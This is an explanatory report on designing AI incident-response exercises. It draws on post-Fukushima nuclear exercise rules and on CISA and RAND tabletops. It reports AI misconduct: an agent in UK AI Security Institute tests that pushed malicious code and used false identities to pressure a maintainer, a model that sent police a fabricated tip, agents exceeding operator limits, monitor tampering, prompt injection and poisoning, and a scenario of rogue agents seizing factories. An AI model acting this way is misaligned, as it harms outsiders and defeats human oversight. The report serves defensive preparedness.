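# Designing AI incident-response exercises: cascading failures, loss of communications and recovery

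## What an incident exercise is and what a scenario does

An AI incident exercise is a rehearsal in which the people who would handle an emergency involving an AI system work through an invented one. Companies and governments hold these exercises to find where their plans are wrong or missing.

Suppose an AI provider's security team discovers that one of the company's models has been sending customers' passwords to an outside server. The team wants to shut the model down, but the company's staff chat runs on it, its paging service uses it to decide whom to wake, and its engineers write and release code with an assistant built on it. The shutdown stops the leak but also cuts staff off from each other and from the tool they would use to write a fix. Customers' products fail at the same time, including some that other firms' services depend on. A day or two later, someone has to decide who may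 examine the model and what evidence is needed to return it to service.

Whoever writes an exercise around this case has to decide whether the failure should spread from the model to other systems, whether responders should lose their own means of communication, and whether play should continue after the shutdown into recovery. An exercise that ends when a manager orders the shutdown tests none of these. US regulators identified the same three areas as weak points in nuclear preparedness after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

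### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or the system fails or acts outside its instructions, and people must intervene to limit harm. In an attack, an intruder targets the AI system itself, for example by poisoning its training data, stealing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or hiding instructions in a web page that the system will read (prompt injection). In a case of misuse, the system works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm, such as by writing phishing messages. A system can also malfunction without anyone intending harm. A model that ranks hospital patients by urgency, for instance, may start making errors as the patients come to differ from those in its training data. Uninstructed action occurs when an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with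 software tools, takes a step that neither its operator nor any attacker told it to take.

Official schemes classify AI incidents in slightly different ways. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST may keep this division when it revises its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on the rest. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, classifies incidents by intent, separating data poisoning and model theft from data drift, user error and unauthorised decisions. The fourfold division is probably more useful for designing an exercise, because each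 kind of incident needs different participants, such as staff who can close accounts and talk to the police for misuse, or staff who know the model and its data for a malfunction.

The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", though the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

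*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the most detailed official treatment of uninstructed action. Its central term is the control incident, in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and in doing so break explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident that need not be a cybersecurity incident. The agencies also define a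 near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives an example from tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised action in the real world. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the result does not show how often commercial products misbehave.

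The guidance defines "uninstructed" narrowly. If an attacker's prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor makes an agent misbehave, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, and the event falls outside the definition. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense in an investigation, where the cause determines the remedy, but it helps much less in the first hour, when responders see passwords being sent outside the organization and cannot tell whether the agent acted on its own or followed instructions planted in a web page. A scenario can reproduce that uncertainty by leaving the cause open at the start and letting the players work it out from the evidence.

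Even full information may not settle whether an event is a malfunction or a control incident. According to the same article, some of Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been led to believe they were in an offline simulation. An agent in that position could do what its prompt asked and still access a stranger's server. Players can usefully argue over how to classify such a case, provided they do not delay containment until they have finished.

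### The stages of a response

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices build on SP 800-61r3, the general incident-response guidance that NIST (2025) finalised in April 2025. They are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

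Preparation covers technical limits and staff readiness. Operators give an agent only the access its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a way to stop it quickly. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. For staff, the practices include severity criteria, a channel for outsiders to report trouble, and drills and simulations of every later stage.

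To detect incidents, operators monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network together. According to the National Law Review's summary of the guidance, they also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something off limits, and keep the monitors themselves out of the agent's reach. Detection can take a long time. TechRadar's article cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which the company did not notice for 72 days. Many scenarios begin when the alarm is raised, a few minutes after the harm starts. The same team would face quite different demands in a scenario that begins ten weeks after the harm, with half the logs gone.

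An organisation responding to an incident must preserve evidence and stop the activity, and these aims can conflict. The practices call for keeping model weights, logs and records of rejected actions, but also for automatic shutdown, withdrawing credentials and rebuilding compromised environments. A team that rebuilds first may erase what it needs to explain the incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the shutdown policies should also cover cases in which the monitors fail or someone tampers with them, so that operators do not leave an agent running unobserved.

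In the recovery stage, operators must verify containment before they restart an agent. Reporting is listed last but happens during all the stages. It includes notifying affected parties and government, and publishing where appropriate. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two activities that are easy to confuse in an exercise. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a particular event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

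It is unclear how well this sequence fits AI. In its report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk. Participants feared that automated attacks and agent failures might outrun human responders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also doubted the standard method of containment, because isolating one machine may not stop an agent that holds credentials for many connected services. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) worries about the opposite mistake, that responders who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. A good scenario therefore makes the players choose how much to switch off and gives each choice a drawback.

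### Kinds of exercise

The vocabulary of exercises comes largely from civil emergency planning. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets it out in its doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The programme is still current. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited comments on its documentation until August of that year. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* lists seven types. Seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games consist of discussion, while drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises require people to act. Four of the seven matter most for AI incidents, and the example of the provider with the leaking model shows how they differ.

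| Type | What participants do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Say what they would do as a facilitator presents the scenario | Nobody knows who may order the shutdown | That the shutdown works |
| Drill | Carry out one procedure, such as revoking the model's credentials | Whether the procedure works as written, and how long it takes | Whether staff would choose that procedure amid conflicting reports |
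| Functional exercise | Do their real tasks, with real tools and channels, against simulated events | Whether alerts, decisions and handovers hold up in real time | What the shutdown does to live customers |
| Full-scale exercise | Act together with other organisations, moving real staff and resources | Whether provider, customers and authorities can coordinate | How the same people would cope with a different emergency |

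The weakness of a tabletop is that the facilitator has to take participants' claims on trust. For example, an engineer says that she would revoke the model's credentials, and the discussion moves on. Her own access may have expired last month, or the revocation tool may call the model she is trying to stop, but the group would find out only if she tried it. On the other hand, a tabletop costs little to run, and its no-fault setting lets senior people admit that they do not know the answer, which they may be slower to do in a timed test.

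Tabletops also vary. In a basic one, FEMA explains, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, new messages change the situation during play, and the organisers work the players' decisions into what happens next. The choice between them affects the three design questions. A fixed scenario can describe a failure that has already spread, but the players' decisions cannot make the spread better or worse.

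FEMA expects organisations to develop plans in discussion, refine them in smaller exercises and then put them into practice in full-scale ones. A drill needs a written procedure to test, and for AI incidents that procedure may not exist yet. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what the field should do. Developing incident-response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though those companies' main business is red-teaming and monitoring rather than playbooks. An organisation without a playbook can still use a tabletop to learn, at least, which parts of one it needs to write first.

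### The parts of a scenario

A scenario is the invented course of events, together with the arrangements for delivering it. Designing one starts with objectives. Without them, the security researcher Brian Donohue told Billy Hurley of IT Brew, players end up in "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard, who directs wargaming and exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that he begins by asking clients why they want an exercise, and he looks for measurable objectives. A technical team might practise its documented procedures while an observer notes each improvised step, and executives might practise deciding whether to pay a ransom.

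The organisers next set the starting conditions: the time of day, who is on duty, which systems are running and what the players already know. They also write down the exercise's artificialities, meaning the ways it departs from reality for practical reasons. These deserve more attention than they usually get. For example, if the organisers use the staff chat to run the exercise, they will be inclined to rule in advance that it keeps working, and the exercise then won't test how players handle lost communications.

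Injects move the story forward. An inject may be an email, a phone call, a false log entry or a colleague's absence; one consultant Hurley interviewed has used a chief information officer stuck in a lift. In larger exercises, the planners keep the injects in a master scenario events list. According to the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, each entry gives the event's source, the player who receives it, the action expected of that player and the deadline. For the leaking model, an entry might read: at 14:20 a hospital using the model phones the duty manager to say that its triage tool has stopped; the manager should start the customer-notification procedure within fifteen minutes. The planners can hold a second call in reserve in case the manager doesn't act on the first.

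Several people run the exercise without playing in it. Controllers release the injects and keep play within its limits. Evaluators watch the players and compare their actions with the plans. A simulation cell, a small group out of the players' sight, plays everyone who is absent, such as customers, regulators, journalists or a cloud supplier. An AI provider needs a strong cell because much of the trouble in a shutdown comes from outside the company. If the simulated cloud supplier always answers immediately, the players will learn to rely on a quick response.

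Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report. It records strengths and weaknesses, how well each capability performed, and corrective actions, each of which should have an owner and a date.

### War games, red-team tests and forecasts

People often confuse incident exercises with related activities such as strategic war games. A war game sets two or more teams against each other, for instance as rival governments racing to build more powerful AI, to explore where their decisions lead. The two differ mainly in purpose. An incident exercise compares what people do with a response plan, or exposes the lack of one, whereas a war game can succeed without a plan. The categories overlap, since FEMA counts games among its exercise types and recommends them for validating plans.

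A red-team test examines the technology. In-Q-Tel describes AI red-teaming as a time-bound evaluation of the risks an AI system poses. It separately offers a 60-minute role-play in which people make decisions about a fictional system that has gone wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA also separate the two, listing red-teaming under technical controls and drills under staff readiness. A provider's shutdown mechanism could pass every red-team test even if no one on duty had the authority to use it.

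A scenario needs only an event that could happen and that would put the right part of the organisation under strain. Unlike a forecast, it does not assign that event a probability. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs tabletop exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that she may combine a natural disaster with a cyberattack, reasoning that a hostile state would strike a utility during a storm. That combination may be rare in any given year, and handling it well in an exercise does not change how likely it is.

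## Nuclear emergency exercises before and after Fukushima

The operator of an American nuclear power plant must exercise its emergency plan every two years in front of federal evaluators. Regulations specify what kinds of emergency the scenarios must cover, so after a real accident regulators can check what the requirements left out. US regulators did this within four months of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Their report, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* by Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), found that American plants had not rehearsed that kind of emergency.

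### How the exercises work

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, greatly expanded its emergency requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Section 50.47(b) of its regulations sets sixteen planning standards, on matters such as who takes charge, how many staff are on shift and how the plant estimates radiation doses. Standard 14 requires periodic exercises to evaluate major parts of the response, periodic drills to develop and maintain key skills, and correction of any deficiencies found. Standard 13 requires general plans for recovery and for reentry, meaning temporary, controlled entry to a restricted area. An operator must therefore have a recovery plan but can meet the exercise standard for years without practising that plan.

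In the functional exercise held every two years, control-room operators look after the reactor while a technical support centre takes over their other emergency duties. An operational support centre assembles repair teams, and an emergency operations facility deals with outside authorities.

The NRC judges the operator's response at the plant in the exercise. FEMA judges the state and local authorities, including whether their sirens and broadcasts would warn people within 10 miles (16 kilometres), the zone for which they plan evacuation and sheltering. The NRC then uses FEMA's findings when it decides whether the arrangements as a whole protect the public. The agencies share the work in a similar way after real disasters. If a hurricane shuts down a plant and wrecks the roads around it, they assess local preparedness together before the reactor restarts.

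Appendix E to the regulations stops operators from repeating a favourite scenario. Over each eight-year cycle, which normally means four evaluated exercises, they must include:

- a hostile action against the plant;
- an accident with little or no release of radiation;
- an emergency that starts at a high level of severity or quickly reaches it;
- the loss of a large part of the plant to explosion or fire;
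- outside help that has to work alongside plant staff.

The accident with little or no release matters because players who evacuate the public in every exercise may come to do it out of habit. The NRC was finishing the revision that introduced this cycle when the tsunami struck Fukushima. Its list includes neither a blackout lasting days nor an accident at several reactors, and it does not mention recovery. Under a separate provision, which comes closest to covering the aftermath, states should practise dealing with contaminated food and water once per cycle.

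### The accident as a test of preparedness

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan's main island, and the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. The tsunami that followed was more than 14 metres high at the plant and disabled most of its external and internal power supplies, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the equipment that cools it needs power. Three reactors melted down and released radioactive material. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

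The NRC asked a task force of senior staff to work out what the Fukushima accident meant for American plants. Its information was incomplete and sometimes unreliable because workers in Japan were still trying to stop the release. The task force concluded that a similar sequence was unlikely in the United States and that American plants could keep running. It considered only weaknesses clearly linked to the accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had adopted some measures without a structured review and later removed them because they brought little benefit. The task force therefore had reason to keep its list of criticisms short, but it still included emergency exercises.

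Emergency planning in the United States largely assumed an emergency at one reactor at a time, although 36 of the country's 65 sites had two or three reactors. Operators had not designed their technical and operational support centres to handle emergencies at several reactors at once, and had not drilled for them. Such an event would also require more responders and protective equipment, and someone would have to decide which reactor got them first. In the most serious class of emergency, the director of the operator's response works from the emergency operations facility. The task force thought that the head of the technical support centre would be better placed to allocate people and equipment among reactors, and found that operators had not fully worked out who would be in command during an emergency at several reactors.

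The NRC's dose-estimation software, RASCAL, could not model simultaneous releases from several reactors, so the agency's specialists improvised by combining the separate releases by hand into one estimate for the site. American plants could not model such releases either. These estimates help officials decide whom to evacuate or shelter. At Fukushima, the Japanese authorities had to extend protective measures to 20 kilometres and beyond, farther than the zone for which US authorities plan in detail.

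The power failure at Fukushima lasted for days. Nuclear engineers call the loss of all alternating-current power, from the grid and from a plant's emergency generators, a station blackout. The NRC already required plants to withstand one for a limited time, but a longer blackout causes additional problems, particularly for communications. Miller and colleagues reviewed the telephones, radios and pagers that staff used at American plants and found that most ran on batteries. Landlines and mobile phones also depended on exchanges and masts outside the plant, which the same earthquake or flood could destroy, and radios depended on repeaters that might have no power. The NRC could not count on its automatic feed of reactor data either, because the regulations did not ensure power for it during a long blackout and many plants still sent their data by modem, over a limited number of connections.

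Even so, the task force thought an operator was unlikely to lose every means of telling the authorities about an emergency. Operators could use ordinary, mobile and satellite telephones, short-wave radio and the internet. The task force doubted that one event would disable all of these (a common-cause failure), because they are so diverse. That is reasonable for the first notification, which is one short message over whichever channel still works. Coordinating repairs at three reactors for a week is much harder, because many people have to keep talking to each other, and satellite phones, mobile phones and radios all need charging. The task force itself recommended a means of powering such equipment throughout a long blackout.

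Outside help was uncertain too. Plants had agreements with local fire services, police and hospitals, but an earthquake strong enough to cripple a plant also hits the surrounding community. Blocked roads may keep out both fire crews and the plant's own relief staff. The fire crews may also have lives to save elsewhere, and the disaster may have destroyed the equipment they promised.

### What the task force recommended

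Miller and colleagues' task force found that drills and exercises at the time covered neither prolonged station blackouts nor accidents at several reactors. In Recommendation 9, it asked the NRC to write rules requiring emergency plans to address both. The rules were to cover facilities and exercises for both scenarios, along with staffing and dose estimates for accidents at several reactors, and communications and the data feed for long blackouts. Since rules take years, the task force also wanted the NRC to order operators to start periodic exercises on both scenarios in the meantime. Players were to practise finding and obtaining equipment from elsewhere, as far as they could simulate it.

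Recommendation 10 covered questions that needed longer study, including whether decision-making authority sat in the right place during a long blackout or an accident at several reactors, and whether emergency directors should hold a formal licence in managing severe accidents. The task force also wanted the NRC to look for a way, such as satellite, to send reactor data without relying on cables that a disaster could cut.

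Recovery received much less attention. Operators and states had the required plans, but these were "largely conceptual" and "rarely practiced". Because recovery and reentry were proving difficult in Japan, the task force said the NRC should continue to work on them. It didn't ask for recovery exercises, although it had asked for blackout exercises. This may be partly because many federal agencies share responsibility for recovery, whereas the NRC could tell its licensees to rehearse a blackout.

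### How the drill requirement disappeared

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every US plant to prepare to keep its reactors and spent fuel cool indefinitely without its installed alternating-current power. Operators stationed portable generators, pumps and hoses, known as FLEX equipment, at all the plants. The order required training but not drills. An industry guidance document, which the NRC accepted as a way of complying, specified a drill every eight years.

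In November 2015 the NRC proposed to turn these arrangements into a permanent rule and make the drills compulsory. Operators would have had to hold a first drill or exercise within four years and repeat it every eight years. According to the NRC's outline, the staff's final draft, which reached the commissioners in December 2016, still included requirements for staffing, communications, training and drills. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved the rule without the drill, staffing and communications requirements. Exchange Monitor reports that the vote was 3 to 2, with Republicans Kristine Svinicki (the chairman), David Wright and Annie Caputo in favour and Democrats Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns against.

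| Subject | What the task force wanted in 2011 | Outcome in the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises on long blackouts and accidents at several reactors | A requirement, with orders in the meantime | No requirement; guidance keeps a drill every eight years |
| Communications during a long blackout | A requirement, including a power source | No requirement; guidance and operators' commitments cover it |
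| Dose estimates for simultaneous releases | A requirement | No requirement; operators have committed to keep the capability |
| Command and decision-making | A review of who decides and with what qualifications | No requirement; the NRC relies on existing guidelines |
| Recovery and reentry | Further work | No provision |

The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* notes that the guidance still includes drills as part of an acceptable way to meet the rule. An operator may use another method without prior approval if it can show that the result complies. It must keep a record of the change, which NRC inspectors can examine.

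The majority based its argument on the Backfit Rule, section 50.109 of the regulations, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on existing plants. The agency may impose a requirement regardless of cost if adequate protection of public health and safety depends on it. Otherwise, it must normally show that the requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the Commission's record of the decision, states that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that no new information had changed this. The majority then found no basis for concluding that the public would gain substantially from moving drills from guidance into the rule.

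The NRC had some evidence for this view. Every operating plant had checked that its staff could carry out the time-sensitive steps fast enough, for instance through timed drills in simulators and walkthroughs in the plant. Inspectors had examined the training programmes, including drills, at most plants. But the agency had never prepared the analysis that the Backfit Rule calls for, and its *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016) acknowledges that the 2015 proposal for compulsory drills came without one. In its notice of the final rule, the NRC added that requiring drills might discourage operators from developing other training methods.

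If the NRC's baseline assumes that plants will keep drilling under the guidance, a requirement to drill adds little almost by definition. But it could add a good deal if some plants would otherwise let their drills lapse.

Baran set out the opposing case in a letter to senators (NRC, 2019). He wrote that the new equipment improves safety only if it works when staff need it, which requires adequate staffing, adequate communications and routine practice. He called the requirements that the majority had dropped "commonsense and non-controversial". Most of his letter, however, concerns the majority's removal of a requirement to protect the portable equipment against floods and earthquakes, using up-to-date hazard estimates. Exchange Monitor's account of Burns's dissent also focuses on flooding. The vote therefore concerned more than the value of exercises, and neither side argued that plants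 should stop holding them.

The draft rule was projected to cost about $1.7 million per site and the final rule about $110,000. That difference covers everything the majority removed, so it does not show what the drills alone would have cost.

The majority has the stronger case under the Backfit Rule as written, because the plants had already done so much. Over a longer period Baran's case is stronger, since practice can fade once a disaster is no longer recent, and guidance gives the NRC less power to prevent that than a requirement would. His case rested on a prediction about operators' behaviour that nobody could test in 2019.

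The NRC's commissioners overruled their staff on whether adequate protection depended on staffing and communications. The staff's original argument, still legible in the marked-up backfit assessment, was that it did, because an operator could not carry out its emergency strategies at all without enough people and working communications. The final notice calls them supporting elements and points out that operators had already promised to upgrade their equipment. It also warns that a separate requirement could hold back strategies that do not rely on staffing or communications. That may be a fair point about some new reactor designs, whose built-in safety features leave less for staff to do in a blackout, but it is harder to accept for an older plant with several reactors, where crews have to move pumps and cables around a damaged site.

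The NRC had a stronger case for not requiring dose estimates for simultaneous releases, a proposal its staff had already dropped. An industry commenter objected that the agency had not shown the requirement to be necessary, and the NRC agreed. It judged that such releases account for a very small part of a plant's total risk, and operators had by then installed the software for these estimates anyway.

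Some members of the public wanted more frequent drills than the NRC had proposed. One commenter argued that skills would decline steadily over an eight-year gap and asked for comprehensive, realistic exercises at least every three years. Another suggested holding them every year or two. The remaining comments on frequency supported eight years, and the NRC kept that interval in the guidance because it matches the existing exercise cycle, so operators can combine the drills with other exercises. With eight years between drills, some employees will join and leave a plant without taking part in one, though the interval may suit equipment that changes slowly.

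The staff also disagreed about how bad the starting conditions should be. In the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Documentation NCP-2016-018*, a record of formal dissent, some of them objected that planners did not have to assume the loss of all electric power, including batteries. They thought the agency had missed a lesson of Fukushima. The guidance assumes that batteries work at first but adds contingencies in case they fail. Plant staff would go to the pumps that run without alternating current, operate them by hand and read certain instruments with portable meters. The difference matters to anyone writing a scenario, because players in the control room who lose battery power can no longer see much of what the reactor is doing. They have to send someone to find out and wait for that person to report back.

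After the rule, the regulations still require plants to exercise their response to losing a large area to explosion or fire, but leave exercises for a long blackout like the one at Fukushima to guidance. The explosion and fire element comes from requirements that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and operators must include it in the eight-year cycle. The NRC had planned to move it into the new drill requirement, but put it back in the cycle when it dropped that requirement.

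### Recovery exercises and the 2026 proposals

Recovery has remained a gap in exercises since the task force reported. In 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that radiological exercises rarely include follow-on disruption or recovery. This finding is about radiological exercises in general, not specifically the two-yearly exercises at power plants, but it suggests that organisations other than plant operators also tend to end exercises early.

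On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposed broad revision of its rules that would, among other changes, make performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the 553-page proposal carries out an executive order of May 2025. The performance-based framework, section 50.160, currently serves small modular reactors, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that do not generate power. It requires operators to show that they can achieve a required result, and gives them more freedom to decide how than a prescriptive standard, which specifies what they must have.

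The proposal would also let planners scale the emergency zone to each plant's hazards and allow more flexibility in alert systems and pre-startup exercises. The NRC would still need reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures. Neither the NRC's announcement nor Power Magazine's summary mentions a change to the exercise that operating plants hold every two years. Chairman Ho Nieh stressed that the new routes would be optional.

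An operator with more freedom might stage a longer and more realistic blackout than Appendix E requires, or might never stage one. Much would depend on whether evaluators can tell if an unfamiliar exercise demonstrates the required result, and the NRC is losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost very senior staff and would replace them with interns and fellows. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports his remarks and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

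The package was apparently still a proposal in early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 August, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final rule. Nieh had said in July only that the Commission might review it around the end of the year or early in the next. In October the NRC finalised a separate rule on reusing data from government reactor projects, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations since the executive order.

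Another proposal, from September, could affect any later attempt to make the drills compulsory. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would change how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing plants. The change is probably to the Backfit Rule, which the majority relied on in 2019. The NRC says it aims to remove outdated requirements and unnecessary constraints, so the proposal seems more likely to make new requirements harder to impose than easier.

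## What AI incident exercises have tested so far

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's eight-year cycle of required scenarios, so each organiser chooses its own. The exercises published since 2024 range from a poisoned spam filter to a pandemic. Most are tabletop exercises lasting a few hours, in which officials or executives discuss what they would do. Several include a problem that spreads. No organiser reports cutting the players' own communications, and players discussed recovery but did not practise it.

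### The first US federal exercise

The US government held its first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its planning partnership with industry, and brought together more than 50 AI experts for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA kept the scenario confidential at the time, as organisers usually do, but has since published it on its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

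The scenario follows a poisoned spam filter and a malicious model from day 1 to day 64. A filter with poisoned training data may let through messages it should block. The attack is hard to tell from ordinary error because the filter keeps running and most of its decisions can look normal. A malicious model is one built or altered to harm whoever runs it. Deleting the model is usually easier than finding out what it did while installed.

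CISA brings the government players in late and doesn't let them hear the first two parts. The companies therefore know things the officials don't, as they would in a real incident, and must decide what to share. If the officials had heard everything from the start, the exercise could hardly have tested information sharing, one of its main purposes.

CISA's exercise covers sixty-four days in four hours, so players get well past the shutdown, and CISA asks them about returning a model to service. But they can answer in a sentence, without having to find clean training data, retrain the filter and convince a sceptical manager that it now works. A company that has never tried this may badly underestimate how long it takes.

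CISA never takes away the players' means of communication during the 64 days. This seems a missed opportunity, because the scenario includes a tampered spam filter. A company that knows about the tampering has good reason to distrust incoming email, including a warning that appears to come from CISA. An inject ruling out email would have made the players look for another channel and shown whether the companies and the officials had each other's phone numbers.

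The scenario may not contain a cascading failure in the strict sense. CISA describes a "multistage AI incident", but an attack can go through several stages without one system bringing down another.

CISA then held a second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators adopting AI tried out a draft playbook. The agency published the finished playbook, a guide to voluntary information sharing, in January 2025. The order was sensible because the first exercise gathered material for a plan and the second tested a draft with the people who would use it. However, CISA's page gives only the first exercise's scenario, so outsiders can't judge how rigorously the second tested the draft.

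### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, a US research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which is in charge of them. One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

The usual format is a two-hour tabletop exercise with ten to sixteen players, who play the president's senior national security advisers. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the issues the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they thought somebody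 should write.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to spreading failure and lost communications. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

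Players in every run first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to the possible culprits were incompatible. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to deter China around Taiwan, but they would have needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue agent was responsible. Some players looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

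They also wanted to switch off the most dangerous systems, but in all four runs they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies running them in time. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to decide what to protect.

In the second turn, players in all four runs recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, and that the players would need a trusted channel of their own. In the other three, as far as the notes show, players planned to coordinate over networks that the scenario had already filled with hostile agents. Four runs are a small sample, but they suggest that a scenario writer can't rely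 on players to notice unprompted that they have lost their communications.

In all four runs, the players asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care because the originals might be beyond repair. The exercise ended there, but a third turn set a month later could have made the players choose which service to restore first and decide how to check that it was not compromised.

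By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 people in the four runs were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. One run had only one official among twelve players. This affects how far to trust the results, because an analyst playing the Secretary of Defense may spot a missing capability as well as anyone but is a weaker guide to what a real secretary would do.

The later scenarios focus less on the technical side of a response. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs through an influence campaign, which escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to attribute the attacks in time. They also concluded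 that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. This is also a communications failure, but it results from poor organisation and would occur even if the telephones worked.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, about a pandemic that follows the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The players' first wish was for better biological surveillance and early warning. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, along with interviews and a literature review, to examine what businesses and civil society could do where governments are too slow.

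RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, on exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appears that is equally capable but has few safeguards, and its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it.

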